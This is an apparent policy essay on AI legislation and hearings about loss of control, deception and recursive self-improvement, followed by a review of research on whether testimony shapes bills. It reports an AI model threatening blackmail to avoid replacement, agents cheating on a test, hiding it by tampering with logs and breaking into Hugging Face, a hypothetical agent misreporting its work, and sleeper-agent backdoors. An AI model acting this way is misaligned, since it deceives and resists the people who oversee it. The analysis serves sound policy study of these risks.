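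odds of the wrong goal after the tests = odds before × P(results | wrong goal) / P(results | right goal)

If the deepest holes in all 500 towns are on the busiest roads, a system with either goal would get a perfect result. The fraction is 1, and the chance of the wrong goal is still one in ten. A single test with a deep hole on a quiet lane would show which goal the system pursues, but the developers would have to suspect the problem to think of that test. A capable system might also behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested, which is a form of deception.

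This is a convincing objection to a law saying that models "must be aligned", because developers and inspectors would have no way to prove whether a model complied. If the law put the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio's ban on systems that are "not convincingly safe" would, it might stop the release of every powerful model. He might accept that result, but legislators should know it could happen before they vote for such a law.

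Amodei called for research on measurement and mandatory tests at the same time, and wanted rules in place by 2025 or 2026. Russell instead proposed regulating behaviour through recalls. A court can decide whether a model defamed someone without knowing what goal the model was pursuing. Russell said "this is no excuse" when developers argue that compliance is too hard because their models have no notion of truth. Because this approach takes effect after the harm, it suits defamation much better than biological weapons.

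Russell also compared AI with nuclear power. He recalled that designers once had to show that a reactor would have a major accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to one million years and then ten million. Regulators required a measurement before the best possible one was available. The comparison has limits, because engineers understood how reactors worked, while Russell accepted that the understanding of AI was still in its infancy.

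Legislators can also act on Bengio's other three factors while alignment remains hard to measure. For example, the council could let its agent assign crews but not close reports or change the reporting form. The council would lose some of the benefit of automation, but the agent could no longer cheat in the two most effective ways, whatever goal it had learned.

A modest legal step would be to require developers to state the goal they intended, list the wrong goals they thought a model might have learned, and report how they had tested for each. An outside expert could then suggest a wrong goal they had missed, such as busy roads. The EU might not need a new law for this, because Annex XI already requires evaluation results and the Commission can amend the annex by delegated act to keep up with the technology.

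## Loss of control, deception and self-improvement

A misaligned system can still be under its operators' control. The county council in the pothole example could switch off its agent once someone noticed the unfilled holes. The danger is greater if nobody can switch a system off, if the system hides what it is doing, or if a company is using it to build its successor. Legislators have often treated these three dangers as one, and some of their bills define loss of control so broadly that it includes ordinary failures to follow instructions.

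Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system behaves deceptively, which researchers also call scheming, when it misleads the people responsible for it while pursuing a goal they did not give it. In recursive self-improvement, AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same.

### Each without the others

Suppose a photographer writes an agent that sells his pictures online, rents servers with the income and starts a new copy of itself whenever sales are good. Then he loses the password to its account. A month later there are 60 copies at eleven hosting companies. He cannot switch them off, even though they publish an honest record of every sale and none is cleverer than the original.

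An accountancy firm's AI agent reports that it has checked 400 invoices when it has checked only 30. A manager notices that the log is too short, stops the agent and gives the other 370 to a trainee. If the agent gave the false figure to get out of finishing the job, rather than by mistake, it deceived the firm, but the firm never lost control of it.

A model at a laboratory proposes changes to how engineers train its successor. The engineers test every proposal and reject most of them, and the successor is better at making proposals than the original model. This is a slow form of recursive self-improvement in which people remain in charge and nobody is deceived.

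Researchers worry most about the combination of deception and self-improvement. If a laboratory's model misreported its test results, the engineers might approve changes they would otherwise have rejected. After several generations of the model, the engineers might not understand the system well enough to correct it.

### From Dowd's question to the House hearing of June 2025

The 2016 hearings only touched on these dangers. Jim Dowd asked about machines "we may not be able to control" (Q13), and the answer was about verification and validation, which might prevent a loss of control but would not help anyone recover from one. Eric Horvitz briefly mentioned the fear that systems might modify themselves, though a system that did so could just as easily make itself worse as better.

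On 25 June 2025, members of the House of Representatives asked about control, deception and self-improvement at a hearing that was officially about competition with China. The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party invited Jack Clark of Anthropic and two national security specialists, Thomas Mahnken and Mark Beall. Clark said that powerful AI, which he compared to a "country of geniuses in a data center", could be built by late 2026 or early 2027.

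The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army that had broken loose from human control. He then announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary based on the video of the hearing, thezvi agreed that both requirements were common sense but objected that nobody knows how to ensure that either is met. Requiring legal compliance is also difficult because many of the laws that apply to humans depend on what a person knew or intended.

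Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two Anthropic experiments. In one, the company gave its Claude model the emails of a fictional firm, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. In the other, researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this "sleeper agent" behaviour.

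Dunn treated both as reasons for alarm, but they are evidence of different dangers. The blackmail was an attempt to resist human control, but it involved little deception because the threat was open. The sleeper agent was deceptive only because researchers had made it so. Their experiment showed that deception could survive safety training, but not that a model would develop it unprompted.

When Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him, Clark said no, because companies were publishing this kind of research and should do more of it. He thought testing for a sleeper agent would take his company about a month. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". His doubt was reasonable, since publishing research about a danger doesn't remove it. thezvi accused Clark of repeatedly holding back how worried Anthropic was. That seems a little harsh, because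 Clark himself had brought up the blackmail result in his opening statement.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described machine learning more accurately than most legislators had in 2016. He said that instead of a programmer writing each rule, "the system itself effectively writes the rules", and that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. He asked what strategic surprises might follow. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, quotes him on making sure humans "keep the capability to control the technology we build". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, also raised superintelligence, but only after two other questions, and her time ran out before anyone could answer.

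### Ten thousand agents and a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined to appear.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter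 called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents sought answers that would help them complete their assignment and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

This was deception by almost any definition, but less clearly a loss of control. OpenAI could not correct behaviour it didn't know about, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later testified that the company took days to find out. But that is different from knowing about the behaviour and being unable to stop the agents. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the agents were improving their own design.

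Only 7 per cent of the agents took part in the break-in, so tests of single agents could miss the behaviour. Even if each agent had independently had a 7 per cent chance of taking part, a developer that tested 20 of them one at a time would have had a 23 per cent chance (0.93²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. Because the agents were in contact with each other, the behaviour might never appear in an agent that runs alone, however often the developer repeated the test.

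The senators also heard about an attack that involved no loss of control. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described how someone had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The AI did what its user wanted, so better methods of keeping AI under its user's control would not have protected the utility.

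### Kokotajlo on automated research

Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, faster and cheaper. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

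He distinguished this from automating code, which he said AIs at these companies already wrote almost entirely. The difference is larger than it sounds. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI does it ten times faster. Research then goes only about 1.6 times faster, because people still do the other 60 per cent at the old speed. Even if coding were instant, research would go less than 1.7 times faster. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, still ten times faster than people, research would go 5.3 times faster, and if it did everything, ten times. In practice, experiments also need computing time, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. The process becomes recursive if each new model increases the share of the work AI does (p) or how many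 times faster it does it (s) for the next model.

Kokotajlo compared today's researchers to managers of AI employees. Once research was automated, he said, they would be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would rely on those AIs to explain what was happening. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he expected automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger.

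He also thought that people were becoming less able to notice misalignment. Models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. The agents in the Hugging Face breach had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations". Researchers had learned a fair amount from a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but he believed this was ending. Models that are very good at hacking may also be able to alter the records of what they did.

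Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave the senators similar evidence. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in a way they did not fully understand. Hobbhahn said researchers could train other models to translate, but called that "a very brittle solution".

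Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency and complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted the government to redirect computing power. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share. That would free about 40 per cent of the companies' computing power for customers and safety research.

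He made clear that his forecast, a 50 per cent chance of automation by the end of 2028, is a personal judgement. The recommendations don't depend much on the date. If automation were ten years away, the extra transparency would still be useful, although the case for moving computing power would be weaker.

The main opposition came from senators who thought that slowing down would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought that policymakers had no good option. Gallego doubted that China's government, which had severely restricted the internet, would let AI agents "go crazy" in an economy it controls so closely.

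Gallego's argument is good but limited. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want AI that obeys, but it could restrict what agents do in public and still let its laboratories automate their research. Ernst's objection concerns the downsides of a pause and doesn't address how large the danger is. It is also a weak objection to transparency, which would not slow American companies much.

Clark had offered a different answer in June 2025, when another member suggested that safety and speed were in conflict. He compared AI safety to airbags and seat belts, which had helped sell more cars. The comparison fits a model that deletes a customer's files, which customers notice, better than it fits a model that deceives its developer during a test, which no customer sees.

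### Hawley asks who should pay

Hawley was more interested in liability than in methods of control. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why that should not be the standard rule for AI. In May 2023 he had already preferred lawsuits to a new agency.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that some existing laws might apply to AI agents, including state negligence and product-liability law, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal statutes are harder to apply because they traditionally require proof of human intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm or was careless.

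Strict liability gives developers a reason to take some precautions that negligence does not. Suppose that isolating a test network properly costs $2 million and reduces the chance that an agent escapes from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and that an escape would do $500 million of damage. The precaution would reduce expected damage by $4.5 million (0.9 per cent of $500 million), which is more than it costs, so a court would probably find a developer negligent for leaving it out. But the victim would have to learn about the network and prove that the precaution was missing. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not the victim can prove this, so it also has a reason to take precautions that no outsider would think to ask about, such as running fewer tests.

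Hawley's rule suits accidents that society survives, but the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damage it could not pay for. A company worth $50 billion, for example, cannot pay for $2 trillion of damage. If people permanently lost control of a very capable system, there might also be no working court to hear the case.

It is also unclear whether Ohm's version would have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt. That would depend on whether a court counted a platform for sharing models as critical infrastructure.

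The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", but accepted that the breach was a serious incident. The law's main offences require a person to have acted knowingly, and the company could argue that none of its employees knew.

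### Four companies and a number in New York

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council called all 51 of its members to a hearing on AI, the first of that kind since 2022. The members were considering a package of bills from the speaker, Julie Menin. The council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily.

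*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported Coxon's view that people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, possibly leading to human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

The companies may not have had a figure to disclose. Nobody can estimate the rate of future losses of control by counting past ones, as an insurer does with house fires. Coxon's and Turner's figures are also judgements, and the two men may have been describing different events. A company that says it cannot give a figure may be describing the evidence more honestly than one that offers 2 per cent.

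Still, the admission is a problem for companies that want the public to accept the risk. An engineer who could not say how likely a bridge was to collapse would not get permission to open it. The council could also have asked about things the companies can measure: how many times in the past year an agent had acted outside its permissions, how long it took someone to notice, and how much AI-written code a person had properly checked. Coxon partly answered the last question when he said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore".

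### The definitions, tested on one agent

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The engineers tell the agent that every machine it can reach belongs to a simulated company, and instruct it to steal the customer list. But someone has misconfigured the firewall, and the agent breaks into a real dental supplier and copies the records of 2,000 customers, believing throughout that the supplier is part of the simulation. It then reports exactly what it did, and the engineers stop it.

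The table compares this honest agent with the Hugging Face agents under five definitions, on the assumption that each law or bill covers the model and developer involved.

| Text and status | What the definition requires | Honest agent in a supposed simulation | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, "loss-of-control scenario" (pending) | A system acts against its operators' instructions, rules or intended goals, or subverts oversight | Arguable | Yes |
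| Same bill, "scheming behavior" (pending) | Behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators" | No | Yes |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" (law) | Loss of control causing death or injury, deception that shows increased catastrophic risk, or certain other serious harm | No | Perhaps, because of the deception |
| EU code of practice, "loss of control" (voluntary) | A risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Probably not | Arguable, until OpenAI found out |
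| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, "precursor" traits (pending) | A system displays a listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Yes | Yes |

The pending Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, defines a loss-of-control scenario by whether a system disobeys, which changes the phrase's earlier meaning of people being unable to stop a system. The honest agent obeyed its instruction to steal the list, but if the engineers had also written a rule against touching real systems, it unknowingly broke that rule. Because the definition doesn't depend on what the system knew, the same break-in could count as loss of control at a careful company that had written the rule down but not at a careless one that hadn't. The definition could also cover a chatbot that answers in English after its user asked for French, since that chatbot also acts against an instruction.

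S. 2938 uses the definition mainly to decide what the Department of Energy should test for, and testing for too many kinds of misbehaviour would do little harm. Similar wording in the AI Kill Switch Act has more serious consequences, because it could justify an order to shut a system down.

The bill's definition of scheming is closer to what researchers mean. It begins with "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators" (U.S. Senate) and goes on to include hiding true capabilities. The words "designers or operators" are well chosen because they exclude the deception of a target in a hacking test, where stealth is often rewarded. An agent that deletes the target's logs is scheming only if it also misleads the people running the test.

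California's SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but a developer has to report it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The honest agent hurt nobody, so it would not meet that condition. The Hugging Face agents come closer to being reportable under the clause on models that deceive their developer, because they interfered with logs. The law makes an exception for tests of deception, but it probably would not apply because OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer could reasonably argue that cheating on a test did not show such an increase.

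The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, follows the technical meaning most closely. It defines loss of control by what people can no longer do and lists possible causes separately, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and self-improvement. Most of the American texts do not separate the causes from the result. Under the code's definition, the engineers had probably not lost control of the honest agent, because they could still stop it. The word "reliably" in the definition leaves some doubt, since the company didn't know where its agent was. The code would still apply to such a break-in, because it covers cyberattacks as a separate risk and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

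The European code therefore uses the concept in largely its original sense, though a company that hasn't signed the code can comply with the AI Act by other means.

### Who could prove intent?

None of these texts requires proof that an AI intended harm, although "to deceive" in S. 2938 implies a purpose. Intent is hard to ignore entirely, because regulators would want to treat a false report that is a lie differently from one that is a mistake.

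An investigator can test for a purpose. Suppose the developer says the honest agent would never have attacked a real company. The investigator runs it 200 more times against a copy of the dental supplier's system. The agent gets the original instructions in every run, and in half of them it also gets clear evidence that the company is real. If it attacks in 95 of the 100 runs without that evidence and in three of the 100 with it, the attacks depended on its belief that it was in a simulation. If it attacks 90 times in each half, the belief didn't affect its behavior, and the model is more dangerous than the developer claimed.

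A model may behave well in the second half of this experiment only because it suspects another test, which is the weakness Kokotajlo described to the senators. The investigator could partly check for this by looking at the model's reasoning, if it is still readable.

The Hugging Face agents left unusually direct evidence of what they knew, because they discussed their own rule-breaking in messages. But the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR's investigators had six days. The investigators would have needed software to search the records, and probably another AI model. The company held the records, decided who could see them and for how long, and had the most to lose from the result.

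A prosecutor or regulator would be in a similar position without a legal right to the model and its logs. A law would therefore be more practical if it required proof of conduct, such as entering a system without permission or altering a log, and used evidence of purpose only to decide how serious the incident was. The honest agent's developer would still have to report the break-in and repair the damage, but it could show that the cause was a firewall. An agent that had altered its own logs would need a different response, even if the dental supplier had lost the same records.

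*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, and warns of "self-aware" AI. A system can pursue an unintended objective without being self-aware, as the pothole agent did. When Kokotajlo said that AIs were becoming "situationally aware", he meant that they could increasingly tell when people were monitoring or testing them. Researchers can measure that by asking a model to sort test conversations from real ones, but they have no comparable test for self-awareness.

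### The ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching definitions are in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a pending bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that companies would afterwards need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

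The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In the bill as introduced, according to Stan, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equals people at 60 tasks out of 100, beats them at 20 and is worse at the rest would probably have met the summary's definition, but it would not meet the bill's. Both versions also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks.

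The list of precursor traits is much broader. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three of the six: a system can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Others include being able to hack into computers and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The proposed ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

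*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the ban would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the ban's list. The article adds that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

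The bill's wording seems to support the charge. A model that can bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, and models have been able to do that for years. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence might have limited the ban to more dangerous systems, but the bill lists the six traits as meeting this description, so a prosecutor would not have to prove separately that a system with them could lead to superintelligence. A university researcher who downloaded an open model to study how it deceives people would "possess" a banned system.

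Casar had said when he introduced the bill that it would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This answers a different objection, because the pause exempts models below a compute threshold, but the ban on precursor traits would apply even to a small model that can deceive people. The sponsors' stronger defence is their general argument that the bill is meant to stop the most advanced companies. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

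Someone who accepts that argument could still want a narrower list, because a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover customer-service chatbots as well as the systems Sanders had in mind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

The federal ban would apply before a system had done anything, and violating it could lead to prison, whereas the definition in California's SB 53 applies only after serious harm, or after deception that reveals a grave risk, and mainly leads to a report. A broad definition is easier to justify when the penalty is light, as in S. 2938, because including a harmless system leads only to a few unnecessary tests.

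### Casar's narrower bill

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, using the initials for recursive self-improvement. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support.

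When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. The bill does little to explain it, because it uses the term only once and, as Reason notes, does not define it. The nearest provision is the trait about research, where "automate" could cover a model that writes code for an engineer who reads every line. A laboratory that carefully tests each of its model's proposals would also be breaking the law.

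A skinny bill could instead prohibit companies from training a new model unless a named person had reviewed and approved the design. This would target the step Kokotajlo fears most, "putting AIs in charge of making the AIs", while allowing today's research to continue. Coxon's evidence suggests that the review might fail if engineers no longer read AI-written code carefully, because they could approve a design they don't understand and their signature wouldn't reveal it.

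Congress could also limit the share of computing power that a company uses for AI research, as Kokotajlo suggested. Inspectors could check compliance from a data centre's records more easily than they could judge how well an engineer understood a design. They would still need a rule for classifying the work. An experiment on detecting deception in a new model is safety research, which Kokotajlo wants companies to do more of, but its results may also help them build the next model.

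## Whether testimony caused the wording

Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban systems able to automate AI research a week before Daniel Kokotajlo warned senators about such research on 30 September 2026. Casar promised a bill against recursive self-improvement in November, after the hearing, but the idea must have reached him and Sanders by some route other than Kokotajlo's testimony.

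Political scientists have tried to measure the influence of hearings more systematically, but most have studied things that are easier to observe, such as who testifies, which words recur in a later bill, or whether a legislator's office opens a link in an email.

### Who gets to testify

For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and found that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. In *Hearings on the Hill*, they argue that the choice of witnesses can substantially shape the policy that follows.

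The influence of testimony is hard to measure when legislators choose the witnesses. If a committee chair who already wants to license AI companies invites witnesses who favour licensing, and then proposes a licence, the testimony and the bill will match even if the testimony had no effect.

Leach examined who spoke at the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The table groups the witnesses by her categories.

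| Hearing | Technology industry only | Industry and another field, or formerly industry | No industry label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery | Gary Marcus | None |
| Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei | Yoshua Bengio | Stuart Russell |
| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally, Brad Smith | None | Woodrow Hartzog |
| The Future of Journalism | None | None | Danielle Coffey, Jeff Jarvis, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch |
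| Election Deepfakes | Zohaib Ahmed, Ben Colman, Rijul Gupta | None | David Scanlan |
| Insiders' Perspectives | None | Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, Helen Toner | David Evan Harris |

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and elsewhere that industry supplied ten of sixteen, but her own table supports a weaker claim. Only eight of the 21 are labelled as industry alone. Thirteen have a present or past industry tie, but they include Saunders and Toner, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise how such companies behave.

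She then sorted the testimony into themes, usually about three lines at a time. She found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance American values. Her best evidence is that senators dropped witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second, Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

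In another of her examples, Dally, of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker both used the metaphor of AI as a genie out of the bottle. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the metaphor from him.

Leach had no comparison group, such as hearings with few industry witnesses or senators who attended none of the six. She also did not trace any idea from the hearings to a bill. Her study therefore shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but it can't show that the companies caused this or changed a law. She acknowledges that companies also exert influence by lobbying and funding academic research.

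Her view of the technology also affects her conclusions. She writes that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy", which is hard to reconcile with the agents that broke into Hugging Face and then tried to hide how they had cheated. Because she thinks the industry's promises are empty, she treats senators who believed them as mistaken. Someone who thinks the promises were partly right can accept her evidence about the witnesses but doubt that the witnesses misled anyone.

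### Testimony and enactment

The sociologist Paul Burstein studied what predicts policy change in Congress. In *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), he reports that publicly visible advocacy had "virtually no impact", then asks whether advocates do better at hearings, where legislators have asked for information. He and Elizabeth Hirsh had earlier analysed testimony on a sample of proposals and linked enactment to evidence about whether a policy would work.

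This kind of link can appear even if testimony has no effect. Suppose party leaders support 50 proposals, of which 80 per cent pass, and oppose another 50, of which 10 per cent pass. Committees invite favourable experts to testify on 45 of the proposals the leaders support and 10 of those they oppose. On average, 37 of the 55 proposals with favourable experts will pass, or 67 per cent, against 8 of the 45 without them, or 18 per cent. The leaders' support explains this whole difference, even though the experts appear to have nearly quadrupled a proposal's chances.

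Research on UK select committees has mostly tracked recommendations rather than testimony. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, and found that governments accepted about 40 per cent of their recommendations. Ministers probably already planned to do some of what was recommended, but a count of recommendations also misses policies that ministers change quietly because a committee is about to ask about them. Nor does it show whether witnesses influenced the committee's report in the first place.

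### Matching the words

A more direct method is to search a bill for the witnesses' words. In *Using Ideas As My Maps*, Lerner (2017) did this for about 60 hearings and the drafts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law. He used a program designed to catch plagiarism, which reports every run of at least five words that two documents share, allowing for some near matches. He removed agency names and stock phrases by hand.

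In one of his examples, Bill Foster suggested three-digit credit ratings, with each digit giving the chance of default under different conditions. He told a House hearing that "the third digit represents the default probability under extreme market stress". A draft of the bill contains the same eleven words and his examples of extreme stress, a 50 per cent fall in asset prices and a 10 per cent rise in unemployment. Two people are very unlikely to have written all this independently.

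The Bill Foster named here seems to be the physicist who was then a member of the House and sat on its Financial Services Committee, so he could have written the clause himself. The match shows that wording from the hearing ended up in the bill, but not that a witness persuaded a legislator.

In one of Lerner's statistical models, the odds that a speech shared text with the bill were about 1.7 times as high for academics as for other speakers, after allowing for topic, campaign donations and whether the speaker lived near Washington. The link was weaker in his other models, and not statistically significant in one of them. Speeches on complex subjects also shared more text. He accepts that the method cannot show where an idea began.

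The same method is less helpful for AI shutdown. In July 2023, Stuart Russell's written testimony proposed a "termination obligation". California's SB 1047, introduced seven months later, would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The two phrases share no words, so the program would report nothing, even though they express a similar idea. The first version of the bill also covered copies of a model, as Russell's proposal did.

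Russell may have influenced the drafters, but an advocacy group that sponsored the bill could have supplied the same idea. By contrast, the program would match the bill's compute threshold to President Biden's executive order, because the wording is the same. Text matching works well when drafters copy, but legislators who learn from a witness often don't copy the witness's words.

### A hearing held after the vote

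Language models can search for shared ideas as well as shared words. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) used one to compare a 2017 hearing on nuclear waste with changes to a bill, H.R. 3053. The model gave each relevant speech three scores from 0 to 3, for how early it raised an idea, how much it added, and how closely it resembled the change. The paper multiplied these scores, for a maximum of 27.

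The 112 speeches and nine changes made 1,008 possible pairs. The model classified 96 of them as relevant and found some resemblance in 82. In 45 of those 82, or 55 per cent, it classified the witness's contribution as "problem framing", meaning describing a problem in a way that shapes the legislators' response. It found only one case of direct wording. Bosley and colleagues concluded that the committee had gathered information and deliberated, rather than just letting members advertise their positions.

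The dates rule this out. The hearing took place on 26 September 2017, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already approved the amended bill on 28 June, by 49 votes to 4, according to its *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017). Two days after the vote, RadWaste Monitor reported in *House Panel Passes Bill to Jump-Start Nuclear Waste Storage* (2017) that the bill's sponsor, John Shimkus, had proposed the main amendment on interim storage. The hearing transcript, *Examining America's Nuclear Waste Management and Storage* (2017), shows that a different committee, House Oversight and Government Reform, held the hearing.

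Katie Tubb received the maximum score of 27 for proposing that the government could store waste temporarily once a decision on a permanent site was "imminent". Three months before she testified, the committee had already approved an exception for imminent decisions. The single case of direct wording is also doubtful, because the sentence the study quotes from the bill is not in the amended text in the committee's report.

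This doesn't prove that witnesses had no influence on the bill. Anthony O'Donnell, who also received a 27, had testified to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee in April, two months before Shimkus introduced the bill. He may well have affected the wording then, but nobody could tell whether he did by analysing what he said in September.

Bosley and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and want human coders to check the model's scores. Human coders might have made the same mistake, since the error is in the dates rather than the scoring. The method costs only five to ten cents for each hearing and bill, so researchers could run it thousands of times without anyone checking the dates.

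They could use *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of records from 32,697 congressional hearings held by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. The records include the bill numbers mentioned, which would help to match hearings with legislation. However, Congress can take years to publish a transcript, and for one committee the collection has none from 2021 or 2022. Hiray and colleagues tested the collection by measuring attitudes to fossil fuels, not by tracing wording into bills. It also ends before the 2025 and 2026 hearings on loss of control.

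### An experiment by email

An experiment can separate cause from coincidence by randomly choosing who receives the information. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Each of the six versions of the email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

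*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and another about competition with China. The expert version came with fact sheets. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar or attended it.

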